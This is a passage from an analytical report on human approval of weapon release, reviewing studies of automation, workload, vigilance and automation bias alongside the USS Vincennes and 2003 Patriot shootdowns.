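Hancock's printed tracking errors conflict with his conclusion. He measured tracking as average error, so a lower number means better flying, and he reports 1.19 for the manual trials and 1.37 for the automated ones. By those figures, pilots flew better without automation. Yet he writes in the abstract, the discussion and the chart caption that automation improved tracking. The test statistics show that the conditions differed, but not which was better. The two numbers may have been swapped in print, which would be the smallest mistake that explains the conflict, but the paper contains no correction.

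The direction of this result affects the argument about release. If the text is right, pilots flew best under full automation and responded to faults fastest under partial automation. If the printed numbers are right and the order of the three conditions is also reversed, pilots flew worst under full automation, when the computer fired. Partial automation would then be better on both measures, and Hancock's case for leaving release to the pilot would be stronger than he claimed.

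The difference in response times is less troublesome but statistically weak. Pilots noticed and corrected faults about half a second sooner when they controlled release. With only 12 pilots, the reported statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 1.04 seconds, so the true advantage could be close to zero or about twice the measured difference. Partial automation also did not produce significantly faster responses than manual flight. When the computer was already doing everything else, pilots did better if they controlled release than if the computer did.

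Hancock explains the result by where pilots looked. The lights and gauges were at the upper left of the display, while the flight path and targets were nearer the centre. Under partial automation, no weapon could fire without the pilot's consent, so the pilot could safely look away from the targets for a while. Under full automation, the computer might fire at any moment, so the pilot had to keep watching the middle of the screen to check its shots. This explanation is plausible, but Hancock does not report tracking the pilots' eyes, and moving the gauges might remove the effect.

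There may also be a simpler explanation. Only full automation required pilots to remember how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly. Keeping count while flying and watching nine instruments could have slowed them by half a second. Hancock acknowledges that the question added a demand on memory, but he discusses this in relation to targeting accuracy, not response times. A fairer test would have asked pilots to keep the same count under partial automation.

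The experiment provides even less evidence about whether a human decision prevents wrong attacks, which is the main reason for wanting one. Hancock reports that total errors were lowest under full automation, but the errors he counted for that condition were the pilots' mistakes in reporting the computer's score. The computer chose the wrong weapon for one target in six, because he had programmed it to. Pilots nearly always noticed, but only after it had fired. Under partial automation they could have intervened in time, and their near-perfect accuracy suggests that most did. Still, each pilot faced only one programmed error, and a cube and a pyramid are far easier to tell apart than an insurgent's truck and a farmer's.

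The short trials also limit the workload result. Six minutes is too short for boredom to set in, and the manual trials were shorter than the automated ones, so the extra effort of doing everything by hand may have had less time to build up. Hancock raises both points. Real targets also appear much less often than once a minute, and long periods of watching cause vigilance problems that this experiment could not detect.

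Hancock nevertheless concludes that pilots should keep control of release "directly on the basis of objective performance outcome". This is too strong, because the conclusion depends on how much tracking error a faster response to a warning light is worth, which he admits is hard to say. The results still support a more modest conclusion, that experienced pilots could approve every shot, at one a minute, without reporting more workload or responding more slowly to faults than when the computer fired by itself. Anyone who argues that human approval is too burdensome for pilots would need to explain why it was not in this case, perhaps by pointing to a faster or more confusing battle.

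### Automation after release

A laser-guided missile that lands within seconds leaves little to automate after release apart from guidance. A group of long-range weapons, however, may fly for a quarter of an hour, during which the target can move, new threats can appear and the crew can change the plan. In *Identification of Management and Supervision Critical Tasks for a Multi-Effector Automated System* (2024), Coulomb, Donnot and colleagues asked 21 French aircrew (17 fighter pilots and four weapon system officers) which tasks in managing these weapons they would want a machine to do.

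Participants worked remotely through a simulated attack on an enemy air-defence system, using a future group of cooperating weapons. The attack involved eight tasks, including changing the target's coordinates, adding a target, altering the weapons' route, adding a newly discovered threat and deciding whether to attack again. After each task, participants rated how critical it was to the mission. They then read descriptions of four ways of sharing the task with a machine and rated how much mental effort they imagined each would take, from 0 to 100.

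In the least automated mode, the system only gave cues that helped the pilot react. In the second, it did the task alongside the pilot and warned of mistakes. In the third, the pilot set the parameters and the system worked out the details, but it needed the pilot's authorisation to act. The researchers call this mode "function delegation", but that requirement makes it closer to approval. In the fourth, the system did everything without the pilot.

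The biggest saving came from the third mode, which significantly reduced expected effort in five of the eight tasks compared with the second. Full automation produced a further significant saving in only two. Coulomb and colleagues describe one of these two inconsistently, as a change in a weapon's function in one passage and a change of route in another. Participants who explained their answers noted that a fully automatic system's choices would be harder to check and understand. They would still be responsible for the weapons, so they might spend some of the saved effort working out what the system had done.

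These ratings can help developers decide what to build next, but they measure only expectations. Nobody managed a real group of weapons or used a working version of the four modes, and pilots may be poor judges of how tiring a system would be when they haven't used it. Only 11 of the 21 gave written reasons. MBDA, a missile manufacturer that is developing such weapons, helped fund the study and employed two of its five authors. The company has an interest in finding tasks that its products could automate, although the weak result for full automation doesn't obviously serve that interest.

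Participants rated changing coordinates, adding a target, altering the route and attacking again as more critical than changing what a weapon does, such as switching it from jamming to striking. At least two of those four tasks can involve a new decision about whom or what to attack. If a pilot releases a group of weapons at a radar and the system adds a truck to the plan ten minutes later, the pilot never approved attacking the truck. A rule that requires a person to approve only the release would let a machine decide to attack it.

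## Workload, attention and time

A rule that a person must approve every new target works only if that person has enough time and attention to judge each one. Operators miss things when they have too much to do or too little. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, draw this relationship as a hill-shaped curve, with performance best at moderate workload. The curve goes back to experiments on mice in 1908, so designers can't use it to determine the workload at which a drone crew performs best.

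### Overload and underload

The tactical action officer, who directs an American warship's weapons in combat, has to follow a radar and weapons terminal, an internal telephone, a chat program, several web pages and a radio circuit at the same time. Iversen and DiVita (2019), in *Modeling of Cognitive Loading aboard Naval Surface Combatants*, point out that nothing combines these sources, so the officer has to combine them mentally. They write that the data can overwhelm the officer, but they did not measure this, and their graph of performance falling as attacks get heavier is conceptual. They also complain that fleet exercises have no infrastructure for recording how people perform.

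Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which people supervised missiles in flight. Although the missiles flew themselves, performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. Overload can also make people confident in wrong explanations, as well as slow. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, which Cummings and colleagues also discuss, hundreds of alarms went off in a very short time, and the operators coped by settling on a few wrong explanations and ignoring readings that did not fit.

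Underload is harder to notice because nothing seems to be going wrong. People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. At the British rate of about one weapon per hundred flying hours, a crew working eight-hour shifts would fire about once every twelve shifts. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) note in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness, just as a heavy workload can.

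Lapses in vigilance do the most harm under veto. In the earlier example of 200 prompts, an operator who missed 5% of them under veto let one wrong attack through. If a long, dull watch raised the miss rate to 20%, the operator would let four through. Under approval, the same miss rate would cause no wrong attacks but would prevent 36 valid ones.

A crew can be both underworked and overloaded in the same shift. It may watch a parked truck from the air for nearly two hours, then have ten minutes in which the truck moves, a bus appears, a controller calls on the radio and the pilot must complete the weapon checklist. If the crew is busy 10% of the time for the first 110 minutes and all of the time for the last ten, it is busy for an average of 17.5% of the two hours. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the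 time. The average makes this crew look underworked, but the crew is overloaded during the only ten minutes in which it might kill someone.

Automation can make an operator's workload more uneven. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) gives the example of an airliner's flight computer, which pilots may have to reprogram in the last minutes of descent because air traffic control has changed the runway. A drone's autopilot has a similar drawback, because it does most of the work during the quiet two hours but still leaves the operator to make most of the judgements in the busy ten minutes.

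### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Many armed forces would like one person to supervise several drones. Researchers estimate the maximum from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right. The formula is:

Number of vehicles = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of work, one operator can manage 90 ÷ 30 + 1 = 4 drones. While one drone flies by itself, the operator has time to deal with the other three before returning to it.

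One operator could handle at most four drones, and would then be working every second of each two-minute cycle. Three drones would take up 75% of the operator's time and two would take up 50%, so keeping the operator below the 70% mark would mean assigning only two.

The formula also leaves out the time a drone spends waiting for help. Cummings and Mitchell correct this by adding waiting time to interaction time:

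Number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting per interaction, the number of drones one operator can handle falls to 90 ÷ 45 + 1 = 3. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that something is wrong.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or military cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of the planning software. The simplest showed the schedule as a table, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

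Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed a problem, and only 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone. Including these delays reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could control by between 36%, with the veto version of the software, and 67%. These percentages are rough because only three people tested each version, but it is plausible that unnoticed problems are the main cause of delay. They are also hard to remove, since a faster computer can shorten the queue for a busy operator without helping the operator notice problems.

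Mitchell and colleagues describe the same experiment at greater length. They report that operators using the veto version scored best on several measures but also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. Operators performed worst with software that predicted busy periods and suggested how to avoid them, because they spent so long trying to perfect the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

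The formula suits jobs such as correcting a route. It works much worse for identifying a target before firing, because it applies to similar, independent vehicles that an operator can safely leave alone for a while. A drone can hold its orbit unattended for 90 seconds, but a crew that looks away from a truck for that long may no longer know which truck it is watching. The neglect time for that task is close to zero, so the formula gives one vehicle per operator. Targets are often not independent either, since missiles from a single attack arrive together and all need attention at once.

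Interaction time also varies widely. A crew may recognise a tank in open desert within seconds and still be unsure about a pickup truck after two hours. Worse, the formula does not include accuracy, so it gives a higher vehicle count for an operator who rushes. With a neglect time of 90 seconds, an operator who glances at each target for 10 seconds could supervise ten vehicles, while one who takes a careful 60 seconds could supervise only two.

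### A time budget for incoming missiles

A crew facing an incoming missile has a deadline, unlike a crew watching a truck, which can often wait. If a missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship first detects it 24 kilometres away, it will arrive in 80 seconds. If tracking and identification take 15 seconds and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach the missile, 40 seconds remain for the decision. If four missiles arrive together and one person reviews them in turn, that person has 10 seconds for each.

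| Distance at first detection | Time to arrival | Time left to decide | Each of two missiles | Each of four | Each of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 km | 80 s | 40 s | 20 s | 10 s | 6.7 s |
| 18 km | 60 s | 20 s | 10 s | 5 s | 3.3 s |
| 12 km | 40 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

Tracking and the interceptor's flight take a fixed 40 seconds in this example, so halving the detection distance leaves no time for a decision. A missile twice as fast would have the same effect. The estimate of the available time is also generous, because it assumes the interceptor meets the missile at the ship itself. A crew that wanted to destroy the missile three kilometres away would have 10 fewer seconds to decide.

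Iversen and DiVita write that American fleet exercises use one or two threats at a time, although a capable enemy might send five or six. A crew that trains against two missiles has three times as long to consider each one as it would against six. Cummings and colleagues report that operators of the American Patriot air-defence missile had about 15 seconds to veto a shot in its automatic mode. In an earlier experiment that Mitchell and colleagues cite, people supervising four drones reported more workload and performed worse when they had less time to override the computer.

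A commander could judge all four missiles as a group and spend the whole 40 seconds on one decision. But the commander would then approve a response to the raid without checking each object in it, and the target list could include an airliner flying nearby. The argument that only a machine can fire quickly enough rests on the same shortage of time for each target.

### Automation that adapts to the operator

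Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does during an operation. Typically it takes over tasks when the operator is busy and hands them back when the workload drops. Cummings and colleagues describe a variant for dull watches, in which the automation switches off for a period every hour so that the operator has to work by hand and stays alert. The trigger for a change may be an event such as a missile launch, a drop in the operator's performance, or a physical sign such as heart rate.

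Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo report an experiment in which military air traffic controllers used a program that recommended descent paths for aircraft. Measurements of the controllers' pupils and heart rate indicated a lower workload when the program came on only in heavy traffic than when it ran all the time.

The other experiment was closer to battlefield conditions. Participants identified targets from a drone's camera, steered a ground robot around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In the adaptive condition, software took over target identification whenever a participant was noticing fewer than half of the map changes. Participants in this condition then noticed more changes than those whose software identified targets regardless of performance, and participants with no automation noticed the fewest. Both forms of automation also reduced reported workload.

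The software took over target identification, which is a problem for weapon release. An operator too busy to notice changes on a map is probably also too busy to check whether the software has identified a truck correctly, so the software would take over that judgement when the operator was least able to correct it.

Timing is another problem. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo acknowledge that performance measures take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a change, so a crew with 40 seconds to decide might be dead or out of danger before the automation responded. Physical signals are faster, but nobody had shown that they worked reliably in rugged field conditions. Unexpected changes in the division of work may also confuse the operator. Letting the operator choose when to hand over a task avoids the surprise but adds a decision at a busy moment. The three researchers recommend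 starting with systems that ask permission before taking over, or at least let the operator refuse.

### Decision aids for commanders

A decision aid can help a commander choose, rather than taking over tasks. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants picked the most dangerous enemy unit and a friendly unit to attack it. One version of the software only organised the relevant information, such as the distances between units. The others recommended a choice by ranking every option, listing the best three, or showing only the best one. The advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

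Correct recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, and recommending a single best option improved accuracy most. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of advice, but not with the version that only organised information. The fall was larger with the aid that was right 80% of the time than with the one that was right 60% of the time, probably because people defer more to a machine that is usually right.

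In *Eyes on the Mission* (January 2026), Jei, Demir and Sasangohar asked 25 people, mostly students with military training, to act as mission commanders protecting a convoy. Each commander directed three simulated drone operators across several large screens, and the researchers interrupted every trial twice with unrelated planning tasks. If an eye tracker showed that the commander had not looked at an important change within three seconds, the main screen displayed a message, a change of colour or a flashing box.

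Everyone completed one trial with these cues and one without, although the eye tracker failed for two people in the trial with cues. The researchers scored each trial out of 100, giving half the weight to the convoy's condition and the rest to speed and to reporting late strikes. Scores were significantly higher with the cues (p = 0.013), but only among people who had them in their second trial. Those who had them first scored about the same in both trials.

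Practice could produce this pattern. If the cues add five points and practice adds another five, people who get the cues second will improve by ten, while people who get them first will show no difference. The average gain across both groups is still five, so the result does suggest that the cues help. After an interruption, the cues made no statistically significant difference to decision time. The median for complex decisions was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, and for simple decisions it was 5 seconds with them and 4 without.

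88% of the participants said they had not noticed the cues, which makes it harder to explain how the cues worked. Jei and colleagues point out that their score is not a validated measure of human performance. The study also can't show whether such cues would stop someone from attacking the wrong target, because protecting a convoy mostly tests whether a commander keeps up with events.

### The USS Vincennes

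On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, an advanced radar and weapons system, but its captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire, so human approval did not prevent the attack.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the flight's seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The American military was investigating itself and had no access to Iranian evidence such as the flight recorder. But the tapes contradict the crew's testimony on several important points, and witnesses on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, support the tapes' record of the aircraft's climb and identification code.

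The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell in the combat centre. About three minutes after the radar first detected the airliner, an operator reported that it was sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings. Captain Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar signals.

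| | What the recordings show | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when Rogers fired | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| Identification code | Only a code of a type that civilian and military aircraft both use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | About 450 knots, by some recollections |
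| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, just over three miles from its centre | Off the usual airliner route and moving into an attack position |

The operator probably attached a genuine military code to the wrong aircraft. He was using a separate device that received replies from one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand. He left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Investigators concluded that the device had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground.

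The equipment does not explain the altitude error. Correct altitudes reached Rogers until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then, 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, an operator began reporting that it was descending, although the operator's own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led the operator to fit the data to the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators also thought he might have confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. One supervisor remembered a figure of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell after the missiles hit it, so some of the testimony probably mixed up events from before and after the shot.

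Rogers also did not see everything the system recorded, though some of what he missed was on consoles a few feet away. He was watching the large screens, which he had set to follow the gunboats and which could not show live altitude. For the air threat he relied on his air-defence officer, who passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout directly in front of him. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

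Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that one piece of information would have been decisive, since a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and this one had ignored repeated warnings. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data.

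The crew lacked attention more than time. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, more than five times the 40 seconds in the missile example. Checking the altitude would have taken one glance. He gained roughly a minute and a half by holding fire between 20 and 10 miles, but the reports he received became less accurate during that time. An officer had also stood up and said that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning did not affect his decision to fire.

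The captain of the Sides saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged that the aircraft was no threat. His position was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and the Sides was not fighting the gunboats. His judgment still shows that a crew could reach the right conclusion from the information available at the time.

Crowe recommended studying how the large screens could show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. This would give a captain information without recommending a decision, like the version of Rovira's software that only organised information. It might not have been enough on the Vincennes, because Rogers would still have had to look away from the gunboats to see the display.

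## Why people defer to the machine

On the Vincennes, officers believed a spoken report even though their own consoles showed the correct altitude. Crews can also make the opposite mistake and believe a machine that is wrong. This matters most when software nominates targets, meaning it proposes attacks on particular people or objects. Human review then prevents errors only if the reviewer sometimes disagrees with the software.

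### Automation bias and related errors

People who show automation bias may rely on a machine's lack of alerts as well as its advice. Suppose software labels a truck as an insurgent vehicle, while the video shows a family loading vegetables into it. An operator who sees the family and fires anyway because of the label makes an error of commission. An operator makes an error of omission if a bus pulls up in plain view and they disregard it because the software has raised no alert.

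Complacency means checking too little, as when an operator doesn't look at the video closely enough to notice the family. An operator who sees the family but trusts the label more may take the same shot. Making the operator look again helps in the first case but does little in the second.

Trust in a machine is justified when it matches the machine's record. If the machine's label has been right in 990 of the last 1,000 similar cases and nothing on the video contradicts it, an operator can reasonably accept it, even if it turns out to be wrong. A wrong attack that follows a machine's advice therefore does not prove bias.

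Algorithm aversion means rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. An operator might ignore a correct warning about a bus because the software gave a false alarm last week. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Vincennes as an example, although the ship's crew overlooked the correct altitude reading rather than rejecting it.

When an aid is more reliable, its rare errors can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Wrong advice likewise reduced the accuracy of Rovira's participants more when it came from the more reliable aid. An operator who has checked 500 labels and found every one correct has good reason to think checking is a waste of effort, and has had little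 practice at spotting a wrong label. Hawley and colleagues add that vigilance can fail within about half an hour even in highly motivated people, and that people who no longer control a process directly are slower to notice a fault and step in.

### What the experiments found

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had people decide whether to fire missiles from a simulated drone. Participants first saw pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot that had introduced itself as fallible agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant judged again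 and chose whether to fire.

| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed it when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group ended up below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. This was possible because the robot disagreed at random with people who were usually right. The students were right 72% of the time, so the robot was wrong in about 72% of its disagreements with them.

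But the participants could not know this, because nobody told them whether their answers or the robot's were correct. The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, it would have been right in 78% of its disagreements with the students, and switching would have been sensible. The experiment shows that people credit an unfamiliar machine with a lot of competence on almost no evidence. It shows much less about whether they would follow a machine against strong evidence, because they had only a faint memory of a symbol to weigh against its advice.

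Participants did show some caution, as they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. In the laboratory, those who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a larger study. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to compare the shapes of the wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

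People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time when the advice came from an AI. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, they counted changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, so these percentages measure influence, not error. The share of changes that corrected a mistake instead of introducing one is a better measure of judgement. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, that share rose from about half to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

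The participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, where guessing would have produced 2.5, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice 3.9% of the time (20 of 516 rounds), compared with 9.0% for the other group (143 of 1,592). In the subset of these rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. Judging by the number of rounds, these figures still include people who had already made the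 same mistake as the AI, so the rates among people who disagreed with it were probably higher.

The result for algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But only about half of the rounds contained correct advice, so the highest possible rate was about 50%. The count also seems to include everyone whose first answer was right and who kept it.

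Training may explain why the cadets did better, but they differed from the comparison group in other ways. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public, and all attended the same American academy. The adjustment for practice scores addresses only part of this. Justified trust requires sensitivity to an aid's record, and the cadets showed encouraging signs of it. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had reportedly undergone extensive testing as when it was still being tested, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

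None of these tasks closely resembles a real release, and Holbrook and colleagues state plainly that theirs bears no resemblance to military target identification.

| | Aircraft test | Simulated drone strikes | Crew above the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person judges | Whose aircraft a picture shows | Which symbol a picture carried | Who is in the truck and what they are doing |
| Time with the evidence | 7 or 10 seconds | Less than a second per picture | Minutes or hours |
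| What the person knows about the aid | One sentence on its testing | That it is fallible | Its behaviour over months of use |
| How often the aid is right | About half the time | About half the time | Much more often, if it is worth using |
| When the advice comes | After a first judgement | After a first judgement | Possibly before any judgement |

The aircraft test is closer to the work of an air-defence crew, who may have to identify a radar track within seconds. It also let participants check the machine's answer against something they could see. Real crews should be less deferential than the participants because they have more skill and more time with the evidence. But they also have long experience of an aid that is usually right, which could make them more deferential. We cannot tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

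### What a second check is worth

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. An operator who judges each nomination independently and catches 80% of the errors lets 20 wrong attacks through. An operator who accepts three out of four nominations without checking them examines only 25 of the wrong ones, catches 20 and lets 80 through.

Checking also has a cost, because operators sometimes reject valid targets. If they wrongly reject 8% of the valid targets they examine, the results are as follows:

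| | No check | Follows the machine in three cases out of four | Checks every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong attacks | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Valid targets rejected | 0 | 18 | 72 |
| Valid targets attacked | 900 | 882 | 828 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 10% | 8.3% | 2.4% |

A person approved all 962 attacks in the middle column, yet the human decision removed only a fifth of the errors.

Full checking prevents 80 wrong attacks but rejects 72 valid targets, slightly less than one for each wrong attack prevented. That ratio rises as the machine improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, full checking prevents 8 wrong attacks and rejects about 79 valid targets, or roughly ten for each wrong attack prevented. As with the choice between approval and veto, rejecting that many valid targets may be unacceptable against incoming missiles but justified for strikes on people in trucks.

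More accurate software can lead to as many wrong attacks as before if the operator checks less of its work. Suppose the software makes 40 errors in 1,000 nominations and the operator, checking every case, lets 8 through. If a new version makes 10 errors but the operator, reassured by its record, checks one case in ten, about 9 get through. The new version saves a great deal of work and loses many fewer valid targets, but it does not make people on the ground safer.

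These calculations assume that the person can get information the machine lacks. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the operator may examine every case carefully and still be misled by the same false data. Suppose such a fault causes half of the 100 wrong nominations. An operator who checks every case catches 40 of the other 50 but none of these, which leaves 60 wrong attacks instead of 20. An operator who usually defers leaves 90.

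In general:

Wrong attacks = W × [1 − c × d × (1 − s)]

Here W is the number of wrong nominations, c is the share the operator checks, d is the share of detectable errors the operator catches, and s is the share caused by a fault that also misleads the operator. When s is close to 1, more careful checking catches almost no additional errors. A second person looking at the same screen would not help much either, but a different sensor or a call to someone near the target might.

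People can also become more certain when a machine agrees with them because of a shared fault. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, participants' confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100 when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement was random.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died, and that in a third incident an American fighter bombed a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked it. The Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which would fit two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets, counting the nine Iraqi missiles that the batteries appear to have shot down.

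The fullest public account of the Tornado's loss is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait at night when the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew's display showed the supposed missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic request for identification, received no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

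A person had therefore made the decision, but the check before it was barely independent of the computer. The Patriot computer already counted the lack of an identification reply as a sign that an object was hostile, so when the crew asked for a reply and got none, they were mostly confirming evidence the computer had used. The same fault in the Tornado's identification equipment misled both the computer and the crew. The inquiry found that it was probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

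The crew had few other sources to consult. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting would have seemed very dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

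By the strict definition, this is a doubtful case of automation bias, since the crew did not override clear evidence that the target was friendly. They did trust a classification more than it deserved, as the Army had trained them to do. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Kahn and colleagues attribute the fault to the organisation's decision, rather than to individual bias, when its procedures require operators to rely on software more than its accuracy warrants.

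In early 2004, the head of the Army's air-defence branch asked the Army Research Laboratory to study how Patriot crews performed. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that he was worried about a lack of vigilance and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, worked on the problem for years. In their 2005 report, Hawley and colleagues use the term "undisciplined automation" for systems that designers build without proper regard for the people who will run them. Such designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which may not form a job anyone can do well.

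Hawley and colleagues report that the boards of inquiry criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Trainees learned facts about air defence and then which buttons to press, but had little practice at working out what a situation called for. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined.

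Deference explains only part of the Tornado's loss. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, one of which was firing doctrine and training. Others included the rules of engagement, the routes aircraft had to fly, and broad classification criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) offers a rival explanation of the Patriot shootdowns, tracing them to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. The broad criteria fit this explanation well because they were chosen long before the crew saw the symbol. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's later account, attributes both shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

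An American review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put more weight on automation as a cause. MIT Technology Review quotes its finding that the operating protocol was "largely automatic". According to SpaceNews, the panel concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors. Giving the operators a larger part would probably not have saved the Tornado unless they also had better information, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as calling the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise" and saying it was puzzled why nobody had properly fixed it.

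### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Training with failures.** Operators who have seen the software fail should be better at recognising when it fails again. Hawley and colleagues recommend realistic scenarios, detailed feedback after each exercise and enough time to build expertise. They also want operators to learn how reliable the system is, why it goes wrong and how to do the work by hand. They base this advice on research into how people become experts and do not report a trial with Patriot crews. The West Point result is consistent with a benefit from training, but the study compared two existing groups instead of assigning people to train or not.

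Instructors would have to add failures to training exercises deliberately. If software is wrong once in 100 nominations, an exercise with 20 nominations has an 82% chance of containing no errors, and trainees may learn that the machine is always right. But instructors can add only the failures they have thought of, as Hawley and colleagues acknowledge. A hidden power failure in a friendly aircraft, combined with criteria that were too broad, might not have occurred to anyone. Too many artificial failures could also push operators towards algorithm aversion.

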